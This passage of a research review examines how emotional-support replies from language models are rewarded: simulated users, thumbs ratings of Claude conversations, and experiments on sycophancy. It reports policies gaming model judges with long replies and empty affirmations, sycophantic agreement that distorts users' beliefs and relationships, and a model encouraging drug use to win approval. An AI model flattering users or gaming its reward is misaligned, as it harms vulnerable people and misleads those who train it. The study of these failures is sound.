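| CARE with RLVER | 91.4 | 95.8 | 55.9 | 51.5% |

RLVER's score of 46.5 is far below the 79.2 that Wang and colleagues reported. It scored 53.1 with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge and 65.0 with GPT-5.5. On EQ-Bench 3, RLVER was within two points of the starting model under all three judges. RLVER does improve on its own kind of test, but the gains depend on which model is judging and barely carry over to a different test.

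MICA beat RLVER by 32 points on SentientBench, but the annotators chose the two about equally often. A choice among three replies is a coarse measure, and a direct comparison might have found a difference. Still, people who read the replies may not notice a large gain measured with simulated users. CARE did win with the annotators, which fits its training on human comparisons, although they too were judging conversations that weren't their own. Huang and colleagues warn that an adaptive reward could make a policy more persuasive as well as more supportive, and recommend monitoring for manipulation and over-reliance.

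*Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents* (Bo, Feng and colleagues, November 2026) gives the simulated user one score for emotional relief and another for cognitive growth, meaning progress in how the user thinks about the problem. RLVER raised the emotional score from 61.1 to 74.0 but the cognitive score only from 56.7 to 59.8. The paper's method, NeMo, reached 88.9 and 69.3, again in the simulator it had trained on.

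NeMo usually gives more weight to whichever score matches the user's current need, but it weights the two scores equally if a reply improves one and worsens the other. A larger gain on one score can still make up for harm on the other, although Bo and colleagues say the equal weighting prevents this. For example, a reply that adds 4 points of relief and takes away 2 points of growth earns 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 2 = 1, more than a reply that changes nothing. To prevent this, NeMo would need a minimum for each score.

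Some systems learn from simulated users without changing the language model. The system in *User-Aware Active Knowledge Acquisition for Emotional Support Dialogue* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) stores strategies that worked and looks them up in later conversations.

Policies can also learn tricks that please a model judge. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), policies trained to imitate ordinary conversation scored well with a small judge model by writing very long replies, repeating affirmations and being excessively polite. When the researchers added a reward based on length, other tricks appeared. Wang and colleagues argue that RLVER did not reward such tricks, but their main evidence is that its scores did not rise simply because replies got longer, which doesn't rule out empty affirmation. The tricks in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* worked less well on a much stronger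 judge, so better simulators should help somewhat.

### How well simulated users stand in for real ones

Zhang, Ma and colleagues report a correlation of 0.82 between their emotion score and a standard questionnaire on the quality of helping relationships. But DeepSeek-V3 filled in the questionnaire based on thoughts it had itself written for the character, so the correlation mostly shows that the model's outputs are consistent with each other. A small check with four human annotators is more useful. They read 100 conversation excerpts and predicted whether the user's mood would rise or fall, and on average they agreed with the simulator 85% of the time. However, they were guessing how an invented person would feel rather than reporting their own feelings.

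*EmoHarbor* (Ye, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated judgements with first-person feedback. Fifty volunteers talked to chatbots about a real problem of their own and rated the conversations, which produced 183 usable dialogues. Language models then rated the same dialogues as if they were the user. The best-performing model was given the text, a profile of the user and an account of the user's inner state. The correlation between its ratings and the volunteers' ranged from 0.41 for empathy to 0.61 for improvement in mood. When the same model was given only the text, the corresponding correlations were 0.31 and 0.43.

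These correlations are respectable but leave plenty of room for error. Suppose a developer picks the best of several drafts using a simulated score that has a correlation of 0.41 with the user's own rating. If the relationship is linear, the developer gets roughly 41% of the improvement in ratings that the user's own choice would have brought. Heavy training on the score would probably do worse, because it pushes the model towards replies unlike any in the sample. The correlations also may not hold for people in crisis, because Ye and colleagues, for good reason, accepted only volunteers in a stable psychological condition.

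Simulated users are also too easy to help. Heo, Jin and Jo (2026) point out in *Stress-Testing Emotional Support Models* that most of them cooperate, explain themselves clearly and accept advice. Their own simulator, trained on 11,066 support conversations from Reddit, has settings for how much the user resists advice, engages and discloses. In most comparisons, clinical psychology students found its messages more natural and more psychologically plausible than those of three earlier simulators.

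Heo and colleagues then had seven support models talk to the new simulator. The models' scores for support skills fell sharply and their ranking changed, while their general fluency held up. The models tended to apologise repeatedly when users resisted, and they kept asking similar questions when users gave short or flat answers.

An automatic judge might have given the models lower scores just because the user sounded unhappy. To check this, two clinical psychology students rated 60 of the dialogues. On a five-point scale, they scored the models 0.9 points lower for comforting and 1.6 points lower for suggestions with this simulator than with an earlier, more cooperative one. Both drops were larger than the automatic judge's, so the models do seem to have given worse support.

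This simulator has limits too. It followed its assigned profiles only moderately well, with an average accuracy score (macro F1) of 0.55 out of 1. Human annotators agreed only 57% of the time on psychological traits such as resistance, so these traits are hard to simulate or even define. The Reddit data also leave out people who never post, and the researchers discarded some conversations because of their length or because they had few upvotes, so the most withdrawn people are probably still missing.

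Ordinary language models are worse at this, scoring only about 0.2 on traits such as resistance and self-disclosure when Heo and colleagues simply told them to play a given profile. RLVER's demanding simulator relied on such instructions, so its poor results may be due as much to flaws in that simulator as to training with difficult people.

### The designer's idea of help

The best argument for simulation is ethical. To repeat the therapy-talk experiment with real people, researchers would have to let a model encourage someone's drug use to see whether they gave it a thumbs-up. A simulator can also generate rare cases in bulk. Williams and colleagues had 76,800 different opening messages for therapy-talk alone.

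A simulated user can also be reset, so NeMo's training tries several replies from the same state and runs the conversation forward from each. A real person would remember the first reply when they heard the second. Other researchers extend the idea by simulating what happens after the conversation ends.

Someone has to decide how the simulated user reacts. *EIBench* (2026), which simulates angry users, instructs its simulator not to reduce anger much in response to one nice line. It allows a change of 1 or 2 points for a generic gesture, and 3 to 5 for a reply that addresses the actual concern. Bo and colleagues build in a theory that people are most open to new perspectives when they are moderately aroused, and need comfort when they are very agitated or very flat. Both rules are sensible, but either may be wrong for a particular person. The policy learns them regardless, and scores well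 because the simulator assumes they are true.

More realistic simulators would solve only part of this problem. A simulator that copied real users perfectly would also copy their preference for replies that take their side, so a policy trained on it would end up much like one trained on first-person feedback. If the designer corrects for that by making the simulated woman prefer reply B, the reward reflects the designer's opinion of what is good for her. That opinion may be better than her immediate reaction, but the simulation provides no evidence that it is.

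Simulated users are more convincing as a test of a model than as a source of reward for training it. A clinician can read a transcript in which a model keeps apologising to a simulated user who resists advice, and confirm that the reply was poor. But if a model scores 90 out of 100 for emotional improvement, the clinician cannot tell from the transcript whether a real person would have felt better the next day.

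## What Claude users' thumbs ratings reward

Researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude, examined whether real people reward harmful replies, as Williams and colleagues' simulated users did. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than half a million conversations that Claude users had marked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations that risked distorting the user's beliefs, values or actions got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. This fits the worry about training on users' approval, but several features of the data could also explain it.

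### Three kinds of disempowerment

Sharma and colleagues define disempowerment as holding false beliefs, making value judgements that are not really one's own, or acting against one's values. Because a transcript rarely reveals what someone values or what they did afterwards, the researchers mostly measured *disempowerment potential*, meaning that a conversation could lead to one of these outcomes. They compare it to the power of a doctor, who controls a patient's prescriptions and shapes how the patient understands the illness, whether or not the doctor misuses that power.

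The woman whose sister left her out of a birthday dinner could meet all three kinds in one conversation:

- *Reality distortion potential* means that the conversation could give the user false beliefs. For example, Claude confirms that the sister has always despised her.
- *Value judgement distortion potential* means that the user hands moral judgements over to the model. She asks whether she is a bad person for cutting off her family, and Claude tells her that she is in the right and her sister is toxic.
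- *Action distortion potential* means that the user hands over decisions or actions that depend on their values. Claude writes the message that ends contact, and she sends it unchanged.

Reality distortion most often concerned what other people think or feel, and it usually came from sycophantic agreement rather than invented facts. Action distortion most often involved a complete script, commonly for a personal relationship.

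A classifier rated each kind as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also rated four "amplifying factors", which are not themselves disempowering but may make disempowerment more likely. One is vulnerability, which covers distress, loss of everyday functioning and lack of support. A parent who has just learned that their child has leukaemia, and is barely holding together, would count as moderately vulnerable. Suicidal thoughts, even passive ones, count as severe, as does an active eating disorder. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability. The more vulnerable the user, the more often the conversation had disempowerment potential.

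### Two sets of conversations

The one-in-300 figure comes from a random sample of 1,499,397 ordinary conversations on Claude.ai between 12 and 19 December 2025. A small model screened out coding help and other clearly irrelevant exchanges, and Claude Opus 4.5 classified the remaining 110,233. By Anthropic's count, about 1 conversation in 1,300 had severe reality distortion potential, 1 in 2,100 had severe value judgement distortion potential, and 1 in 6,000 had severe action distortion potential. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe distortion potential of some kind.

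That sample shows how common the problem is but contains no ratings. The ratings come from a separate set of 563,612 conversations between October 2024 and November 2025 that users chose to rate. Users gave 79.8% of these conversations a thumbs-up.

To check the classifier, a person labelled 50 conversations on all seven scales. Opus's labels matched the person's 74% of the time and were within one level 96% of the time. The 96% figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because on a four-level scale a classifier that always output "mild" would be within one level of everything except "severe".

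### Who clicks

Most people never rate a conversation, and those who do may differ from those who don't. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, argue that the people who click are mostly very pleased or very displeased. In one deployed system they cite, the ratings implied a quality of 34%, but a corrected estimate was 83%. They assume that dissatisfied users click more often, which may not be true of Claude's users.

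Suppose a share q of users are satisfied, and dissatisfied users are k times as likely to click as satisfied ones. Then:

share of thumbs-up = q / (q + k × (1 − q))

If satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to click, Claude's 79.8% thumbs-up share could mean that about 80% of users are satisfied. If dissatisfied users click 2.5 times as often, 91% are satisfied. If satisfied users click 2.5 times as often, only 61% are. Collecting more clicks would not help, because the observed percentage depends on both the share of users who are satisfied and how often each group clicks relative to the other, and neither is known. Morandi and Viswanathan found the same problem in a more detailed model, and could get close to the true figure only by adding outside assumptions about how often people click.

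Self-selection can also create a false difference between types of conversation. In an invented example, 80% of users who get coding help are satisfied, as are 80% of users who get personal advice. Coders are equally likely to leave a rating whether or not they are satisfied. People who dislike the personal advice tend to close the window instead, so they rate it half as often as those who like it. Thumbs-up then make up 80% of the ratings for coding and about 89% for personal advice.

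Privacy concerns may also deter some users from rating. Anthropic explains that clicking a thumb shares the full text of the conversation with the company, though anonymously. Someone who has just described a suicide attempt may not want to share that, whatever they thought of the reply.

A developer who trains on thumbs ratings, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, gets ratings only from users who choose to click. Their ratings are therefore a poor guide to what users in general want, but the model can still learn any preference they share.

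### Higher ratings for riskier conversations

Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential had a higher thumbs-up rate than the baseline for all rated conversations. This held for all three kinds of disempowerment potential. The pattern was also consistent across topics, so generous ratings for relationship advice can't fully explain it. The ratings suggest that users did not find these conversations obviously unpleasant.

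But some of the high approval may come from how the classifier worked. Under its instructions, users who keep questioning the model count as less at risk, and its description of severe reality distortion includes a user who rarely or never pushes back. Suppose Claude tells two people that their neighbours are spying on them. One is grateful and gives a thumbs-up, while the other argues and gives a thumbs-down. The classifier is more likely to rate the first conversation as severe, even though Claude's replies were the same.

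Timing could widen the gap further. The monthly thumbs-up rate rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.6% in November 2025, and disempowerment potential became more common over the same period, so risky conversations came disproportionately from months when ratings were higher overall. Suppose the thumbs-up rate was 77% in the first half of the period and 83% in the second, and risky conversations were three times as common in the second half. The thumbs-up rate for risky conversations would then be 81.5%, against 80% overall, even if users had no preference for them. Comparing conversations within the same month would remove this effect.

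Self-selection may partly explain the rise in disempowerment potential. As models improve, fewer people click to complain about broken code, so personal conversations make up more of the ratings. Sharma and colleagues list this among several possible explanations and don't choose between them. They also found that in months when mental health conversations made up more of the ratings, a larger share of those conversations had disempowerment potential (a correlation of 0.92). But both shares rose over the 14 months, so they would correlate even if neither affected the other.

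The ratings also apply to whole conversations, some of which ran to more than 100 exchanges. The thumbs data don't show how the same user would have rated a different reply. The woman might give a thumbs-up to reply A, which agrees that her sister was cruel. If she would also have given one to reply B, which asks about other explanations, her approval of A is no reason to train a reward model to score A above B.

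### When users find out

Sharma and colleagues also looked for *actualised* disempowerment, where the user's own words suggest that the harm had already happened. It was rare. In the December sample, 0.048% of conversations contained signs that the user had adopted a false belief, and 0.018% contained signs of an action that the user regretted. Among the rated conversations, the thumbs-up rate depended on the kind of harm:

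| What the transcript suggests | Thumbs-up rate |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind | Above baseline |
| The user adopted a false belief | Above baseline |
| The user acted on Claude's guidance and regretted it | Well below baseline |
| The user took on a value judgement and later disowned it | Well below baseline |

The actions users regretted were often messages to partners, former partners or relatives, which Claude had drafted or coached. Some users told Claude "it wasn't me". Users who had adopted false beliefs were more likely to say that Claude had opened their eyes. Some had sent confrontational messages or ended relationships because of those beliefs, but most still held them.

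Much of this contrast follows from the definitions. The classifier could mark an action or a value judgement as actualised only if the user expressed regret or something close to it, but it could mark a false belief without any regret. In one of its sample phrases for false beliefs, the user thanks the model for opening their eyes. Users will naturally rate advice badly if they regret following it and well if they are thankful for it. The result for value judgements is especially weak, because the researchers found no clear example while building the classifier, and none in the December sample.

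The contrast still helps to explain when first-person feedback can correct itself. The reply must lead to something the user recognises as a mistake, and the user must connect that mistake with the reply and come back to rate it. All of this can happen within an hour if the woman sends a harsh message and her sister blocks her. But if she comes to believe that her sister despises her, it may never happen, because she will take her sister's continued silence as more proof that Claude was right.

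Regret can also come too late to change the average much. Suppose 1,000 people each send a message that Claude wrote for them, and 100 rate the conversation straight away, 90 with a thumbs-up. Within a month, 400 of the 1,000 regret sending the message, but only 10 of those 400, who hadn't rated the conversation before, return to give a thumbs-down. The thumbs-up rate is then 90 out of 110, or 82%, although only 60% of the senders have no regrets. Asking everyone a month later, as some well-being trials do, would reveal the difference.

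### What a standard reward model prefers

Sharma and colleagues tested whether a reward model used in training shares the users' apparent preference. They used a standard one, about the size of Claude Sonnet 4.5, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies.

The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations that each ended with a message inviting a disempowering reply, such as a plea to be told what to do. They kept the 360 that most often drew such replies from a smaller model instructed to validate users and give them firm directions. Claude Sonnet 4.5, without those instructions, then wrote 32 replies to each conversation, and Opus graded whether each reply supported disempowerment. Finally, they used best-of-N sampling, which picks the reply with the highest reward.

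Picking from more drafts did not change the share of disempowering replies much. On average, then, the reward model scored these replies neither much higher nor much lower than others, though it may have scored them higher on some prompts and lower on others.

This is consistent with the thumbs result because the reward model was used to choose between replies to the same message, whereas the thumbs analysis compared different people's conversations. If trusting users both hand over more decisions and rate more generously, the thumbs data will show a link between the two that disappears when the message is held constant. The reward model was also trained to favour honesty and harmlessness, which may have offset any tendency to favour replies that please users. A reward model trained only on thumbs ratings could behave differently, but the researchers did not test one.

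Best-of-32 also optimises less strongly against the reward model than reinforcement learning, which can push a policy into replies that the reward model scores unreliably. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on a commercial social chatbot, describes a version that beat the previous one in 70.7% of comparisons scored by a reward model trained on user traffic. When users tried the new version, a measure of engagement fell by 2.9%. It had also begun to overuse emojis.

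The grader is another source of doubt. Sharma and colleagues found that it sometimes gave different labels to replies with no apparent difference. It also labelled replies with identical advice differently just because one added a phrase like "but you know best". They conclude that the true effect may be smaller than the measured one. But random errors could also hide a real effect. If the grader mislabelled 20% of replies in each direction, a 10-point rise in disempowering replies would be measured as 6 points. So the flat result is decent evidence against a strong preference but poor evidence against a mild one.

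It is also debatable whether the replies labelled disempowering were worse. In one published example, the user has a report due at five, has not eaten by one o'clock, and begs the model to decide what to do next. The reply labelled disempowering tells them to eat, take a short break and then work for 45 minutes. The other reply also tells them to eat and then go back to the report, but ends by asking which option sounds more doable. The reward model scored the first reply 0.84 and the second −0.14. If those scores follow the Bradley-Terry formula, they imply that raters would prefer the first about 73% of the time. Raters who prefer it might be right, since a tired and hungry person may not want another decision to make.

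Sharma and colleagues propose training reward models to account for users' empowerment, but warn against applying that goal to people in acute crisis. Someone who is about to hurt themselves needs safety and support first, and a reply that hands the decision back to them could delay both.

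## Experiments in which the person seeking support gives the rating

Claude's users decided what to discuss and whether to rate a reply, so their thumbs ratings cannot show that agreement causes approval. An experimenter can test this by randomly assigning people to an agreeable or a disapproving model. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three such experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. Participants rated the replies and said how willing they were to mend the quarrel they were discussing.

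### Agreement in a quarrel

In the most realistic experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot for eight turns. Some got a version that endorsed what they had done, and the rest got one that disapproved. The agreeable version endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do.

Cheng and colleagues found that, across 11 of those models, AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a reply to a critic in Science, they accept that any single human baseline is imperfect, since people use AI as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider.

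In the other two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma adapted from Reddit and read one reply. Reddit readers had judged the original poster to be in the wrong. The table shows how much an agreeing reply changed each answer, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Participants' answers | Imagined dilemma (804 people) | Imagined dilemma (801 people) | Real conflict (800 people) |
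|---|---|---|---|
| I was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| I am willing to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| The reply was good | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| I trust the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| I would come back with similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Repair meant apologising, taking the initiative to improve things or changing one's own behaviour. In all three experiments, participants preferred the replies that made them less willing to do this. Of the letters they wrote to the other person, 75% in the disapproving condition contained an apology or admission of fault, compared with 50% in the agreeing condition.

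Training can enlarge the seemingly small difference in quality ratings. The published confidence interval for the live chat implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If the ratings were roughly normally distributed, a random user of the agreeable model would give a higher rating than a random user of the other model about 59% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that is a reward gap of 0.37. With β at 10 (an invented value), a policy that initially wrote both kinds of reply equally often would end up writing the agreeable kind 98% of the time.

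Participants could also rate a reply more highly without being more influenced by it. In the second imagined-dilemma experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply, although AI had written every reply. The replies attributed to a person scored 0.64 points higher for quality but influenced participants' view of the quarrel no more than the others did.

Participants often called the agreeable models "objective" or "fair", possibly because of how the models worded their replies. In an example from Stanford University (2026), a user had pretended to their girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed. The model replied that these actions, "while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship. This sounds like the neutral outside opinion the user had asked for.

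Whether the agreeable model did any harm depends on who was at fault in the conflict. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in an earlier version of the paper that they deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts with fairly low stakes. Some participants may have owed nobody an apology, and the agreeable model may have been right to support them. The imagined dilemmas mostly avoid this problem, but the participants who responded to them had no real relationship to lose. All three experiments measured what people intended to do, not whether they did it.

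The comparison model in Cheng and colleagues' study also disapproved, so criticism may account for part of the difference. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compared an agreeable model with a neutral one that offered several perspectives without taking sides. In an experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with the agreeable model did not make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Cheng and colleagues used different measures, but the result suggests that disapproval may have caused a good part of the earlier effect.

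Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly to unlabelled agreeable, neutral and challenging models, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the agreeable one. Those who chose it were especially likely to say it had understood them best, but no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. In a separate three-week trial, users of the agreeable model were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than users of the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), a difference that a rating of the chatbot would not measure.

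### Choosing an AI listener and getting one

These experiments gave everyone an AI to talk to, whereas in ordinary life people decide whether to use a chatbot. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) separated people's choice of listener from the listener they got in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*.

The first study, with 250 people, measured only beliefs and choices. Participants recalled a significant emotional experience from the past month and chose whether to tell an AI or another participant about it. About three quarters chose the AI. In this study and the next two, people who chose the AI thought it far less judgemental than a stranger and almost as supportive. People who chose a human thought humans much more supportive than the AI and no more judgemental.

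The second and third studies, with 851 and 850 people, added a five-minute text conversation. After participants had chosen, the researchers randomly paired them with either an AI or another participant and told them which. The AI was GPT-4o in one study and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. Human and AI listeners received the same instructions to be supportive and empathetic.

On a seven-point scale, people who chose the AI and got it rated their satisfaction with the conversation 1.2 points higher than people who chose the AI but got a human, and 1.3 points higher than people who chose a human and got one. People who chose a human but got the AI did not rate their listener's empathy or their own enjoyment significantly higher than people with human listeners did. They were still about half a point more satisfied, so the paper's title is a little too strong.

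A language model then scored the empathy in the AI's messages. The scores were nearly the same whether or not the participant had chosen the AI, so the difference in ratings probably came from the participants. The messages may still have differed in ways other than empathy.

Shi and colleagues randomised which listener people got but could not randomise which one they chose, and people who choose an AI may simply like AI more. Getting their choice did not raise ratings among people with human listeners, as it should have if getting one's choice were enough. But disappointment may have cancelled out the effect, because people who chose a human and got one received less emotional support than they had expected.

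A developer's ratings come largely from people who chose to use the chatbot, so the average rating may poorly predict how well the same replies would suit someone who would rather talk to a friend but has nobody available. This matters less if enthusiasm for AI raises the scores of all replies equally, since training depends on differences between replies. But people who choose an AI to avoid judgement may also mark down replies that sound judgemental. The woman whose sister left her out might then prefer reply A, which takes her side, to reply B, which asks about other explanations. This is conjecture, because Shi and colleagues did not compare different kinds of reply.

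### Preferences that change with use

After the five-minute conversation, participants said whether they would choose an AI or a human stranger next time. Of those who had talked to the AI, 70.1% chose an AI, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. The gap appeared regardless of which listener they had first wanted.

The group sizes in Shi and colleagues' study suggest that most of the movement was towards humans, although the researchers emphasise the pull towards AI. Before the conversation, about 68% of the AI group and 62% of the human group had chosen an AI. The AI group therefore barely moved, while the human group moved about 17 percentage points towards humans. The comparison is rough because the wording of the question changed slightly.

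The fourth study, a 28-day experiment run with OpenAI, gives better evidence of a shift towards AI. It analysed 981 people who used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their choice. On the first and last days, participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues, and they could name both a chatbot and a human.

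| Assigned topic | Would choose AI, day 1 | Would choose AI, day 28 | Would choose a human, day 1 | Would choose a human, day 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Own choice | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |
| All participants | 25.4% | 31.9% | 82.1% | 76.5% |

Everyone used ChatGPT, so familiarity alone does not explain the shift, and the personal conversations seem to have caused it. Participants were also more likely to choose AI at the end if ChatGPT had often validated their feelings. That link may not be causal, because people who seek more support probably receive more validation.

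The study recorded stated preferences, not whom people actually turned to. The 981 participants were only 39% of the 2,539 people who enrolled. Many of the others dropped out or missed too many tasks, and may have liked the conversations less.

Using a model can therefore change its raters as well as the model itself. In an invented example, 60 of 100 users prefer replies that take their side, and 40 prefer replies that question them. Training on these ratings makes the model more agreeable. Ten of the 40 leave, and three of the remaining 30 come to like agreement. Now 63 of the 90 remaining users prefer agreeable replies, which is 70% instead of 60%. The training caused this increase, but the developer could mistake it for evidence that the training was right. Shi and colleagues measured a shift between AI and humans, and a similar shift between kinds of reply is only a possibility.

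### What the person seeking support knows

Researchers were collecting support seekers' own ratings before ChatGPT existed. *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) describes the ESConv dataset, for which trained crowdworkers supported other crowdworkers who described a problem, usually a current one. The seekers rated the supporter's helpfulness after every two messages, and about 80% of the ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5.

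Liu and colleagues also used seekers' ratings to decide which conversations were good enough to keep. They left out the counselling skill of challenging irrational beliefs, which they thought too difficult for untrained people. According to *Before and After ChatGPT* (2026), the dataset had 330 citations by June 2025. One later system, *FADO* (2022), used feedback in training to encourage some support strategies and penalise others.

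Suh, Le and colleagues (2025) collected more detailed ratings in *SENSE-7*. Over about four weeks, 109 employees of a large technology company had 695 conversations with chatbots when they wanted help, and 30% of the conversations concerned personal issues. After each conversation, the employees rated every reply for empathy, both overall and on seven dimensions, such as whether the chatbot understood their feelings and responded appropriately.

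Participants' comments explain some scores that would puzzle an observer. One participant typed "simple steps to adopt", meaning leadership skills, but the chatbot thought they wanted to adopt a child. The same person marked replies down for not including videos, but had never asked for any. Another felt heard because the chatbot remembered that they had been cutting their dog's walks short.

Another participant described their guilt and heartbreak over suing their own sister. The chatbot said it could not help and suggested a mental health professional or a trusted person. The participant understood the recommendation but called the reply "a 'cry out' for help met with 'I can't help you'". An observer might approve of the same reply as a safe answer.

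People also differed considerably in how they scored conversations. The factors Suh and colleagues measured, including the chatbot, the topic and participants' traits, accounted for 29% of the variation in overall empathy scores. Other stable differences between participants accounted for another 20%. Conversations with at least one poor reply scored 0.66 points lower overall on a five-point scale.

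GPT-4o could not predict the scores well from the conversations. The rank correlation between its scores and the participants' was 0.37. It gave exactly the right level 49% of the time, but a program that always answered "very good" would have been right 47% of the time. It was within one level 96% of the time, but a program that always answered "good" would have been within one level 97% of the time.

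Suh and colleagues did not have human observers rate the same conversations, so their results don't show how much another person would miss. The participants also worked at a technology company and had a fairly positive attitude to AI, and about 70% of the conversations were about information tasks or problems at work.

Some of what users know is also hard to use in training. If a user never mentions wanting videos, a reward model cannot infer from the text why the reply got a low score. It could still learn more general lessons, such as that asking about an unclear request is better than guessing what it means.

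### Authority over what helps

The *SENSE-7* comments support the argument that people have authority over what helps them. One reason is that a reply's helpfulness depends on a person's aims, history and feelings, which that person usually knows better than an observer does. Another is that adults have a right to decide what support to accept, even unwisely, because they have to live with the result.

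This authority has limits even when someone is calm. The woman knows whether reply B felt like a lecture, but she may not know why her sister left her out. She has a right to choose agreement for herself, but that does not determine what a company should train a model to tell everyone else. A rating used in training affects other users and may affect people, like the sister, who never use the chatbot.

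Distress can weaken a person's judgement when they most need support. Someone who feels worthless may think a reply is honest because it agrees with them. Defenders of first-person feedback can answer that distress does not affect every judgement equally. A person in despair can often still tell that a reply misunderstood them, and they could say in advance, while well, what kind of support they want. This argument is good for someone having an ordinary bad day, but weak for someone in psychosis or an acute suicidal crisis.

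Excluding distressed users would not solve the problem. Cheng and colleagues chose fairly low-stakes conflicts, and participants still preferred the replies that made them less willing to repair the relationship. This held across personality traits and demographic groups.

People's preferences also adapt to what is available. Someone who gets used to instant agreement may start to find ordinary friends hard work. Ibrahim and colleagues found a small effect of this kind after a single conversation. People who had used the agreeable model expected that making someone close to them understand would take more effort, and they felt less need to discuss the problem further.

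But people also change their preferences because they learn something. Participants who had wanted a human listener and got an AI found it more supportive than they had expected, and those who talked to a human found the listener less judgemental than they had feared. The shift in the 28-day study could come from learning, habit or both. To find out which, researchers would need to check whether the people who moved towards AI were better off for it.

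Influence is harder to deal with because a reply can change the beliefs a person uses to rate it. If reply A convinces the woman that her sister is cruel, she may rate it highly for being right. Defenders can point out that friends, doctors and therapists influence people too, and that clients' ratings in psychotherapy have the same weakness. It would be unreasonable to ignore everyone a conversation has influenced.

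A fairer test is whether the woman would stand by her rating after learning how the model had influenced her, for example that it takes the user's side in most quarrels. None of these experiments tested that. Cheng and colleagues' experiment with labels came closest, and its result is not encouraging. Participants who knew that AI had written the reply rated it lower but were just as influenced by it.

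A developer could instead ask users only about things they can judge well. The woman can say whether the model understood her, even if she cannot say whether its account of her sister is true. Ibrahim and colleagues' participants seem to have made a similar distinction when they chose the agreeable model for its understanding rather than its advice. But someone who likes a conversation may give it high marks for everything. In *SENSE-7*, participants' final scores on the seven dimensions rose and fell almost together (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency between questions, was 0.94).

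## Lay raters who read someone else's conversation

A stranger who reads the woman's conversation has no quarrel with her sister, so they might notice more easily than she would that a reply favours her. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, tested whether readers notice this. The raters were 94 adults in the United States who read other people's Reddit posts and a model's replies to them, so despite its title, the study concerns third-party feedback.

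### Soothe, Reframe and Endorse

Chi and colleagues scored replies for nine behaviours, then grouped the nine into three measures using factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which scores rise and fall together. The examples below are invented.

| Measure | Behaviours it combines | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Soothe | Validating feelings, calming the person, affirming their worth | "Being left out hurts, and your anger makes sense." |
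| Reframe | Offering another interpretation, explaining the psychology, disputing the person's view of who is to blame | "Could she have thought you were away that week?" |
| Endorse | Stating a guess about motives or the future as fact, agreeing about who is to blame, adding emotional intensity | "She did it because she has never respected you." |

Soothe is broader than emotional validation because it includes praise. A reply that scores on Endorse can also work against the user. If the woman blames herself for the rift, a reply scores on Endorse if it agrees with her and on Reframe if it tells her she did nothing wrong.

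Endorse had almost no correlation with Soothe (0.04), so a reply can be very comforting without taking sides. Raters can also score part of Endorse without knowing whether the sister really is cruel, because they only have to notice that the reply presents a guess about her motives as a fact.

GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, answered each of 2,991 posts three times: with no special instructions, as a close friend of the writer, and as the writer's licensed therapist. About half the posts were venting and half asked for advice. Two other models scored the replies. The table shows how many standard deviations each prompt moved the scores from the default.

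| Prompt | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | +0.35 | −0.08 | +0.21 |
| Therapist | +0.48 | +0.22 | −0.10 |

Both prompts made the replies more comforting, but the friend prompt increased endorsement and the therapist prompt reduced it. Compared with therapist replies, friend replies stated guesses about motives or outcomes as fact 13 percentage points more often and agreed about blame 7 points more often. The effects are modest, but they came from a two-sentence instruction. Differences in length do not explain the gap in endorsement, which grew when Chi and colleagues adjusted for length.

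The model also endorsed more when people vented than when they asked for advice, and the choice between friend and therapist made more difference when they vented. An earlier run with GPT-5.3 and differently worded prompts produced effects in the same directions but of different sizes, so the exact figures probably depend on the wording.

### What the readers noticed

Each of the 94 participants read one post and its three replies, without knowing that a model had written the replies. They scored each reply on the nine behaviours and rated its helpfulness and desirability. Each of the 90 replies received about three sets of ratings. Two annotators from a university's professional counselling programme independently scored 60 of the replies.

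| | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between the two experts (kappa) | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Reliability of a single lay rater (ICC) | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Where both experts marked a behaviour as present, most lay raters did too | 86% | 67% | 60% |
| Where both experts marked it as absent, most lay raters did too | 59% | 80% | 86% |

Endorse has an ICC of 0.08, so one reader's score is a poor predictor of another's. A developer would have to average the scores of about 46 readers to reach a reliability of 0.8, compared with about 10 for Soothe. Even then, the average would miss any endorsement that readers generally fail to see.

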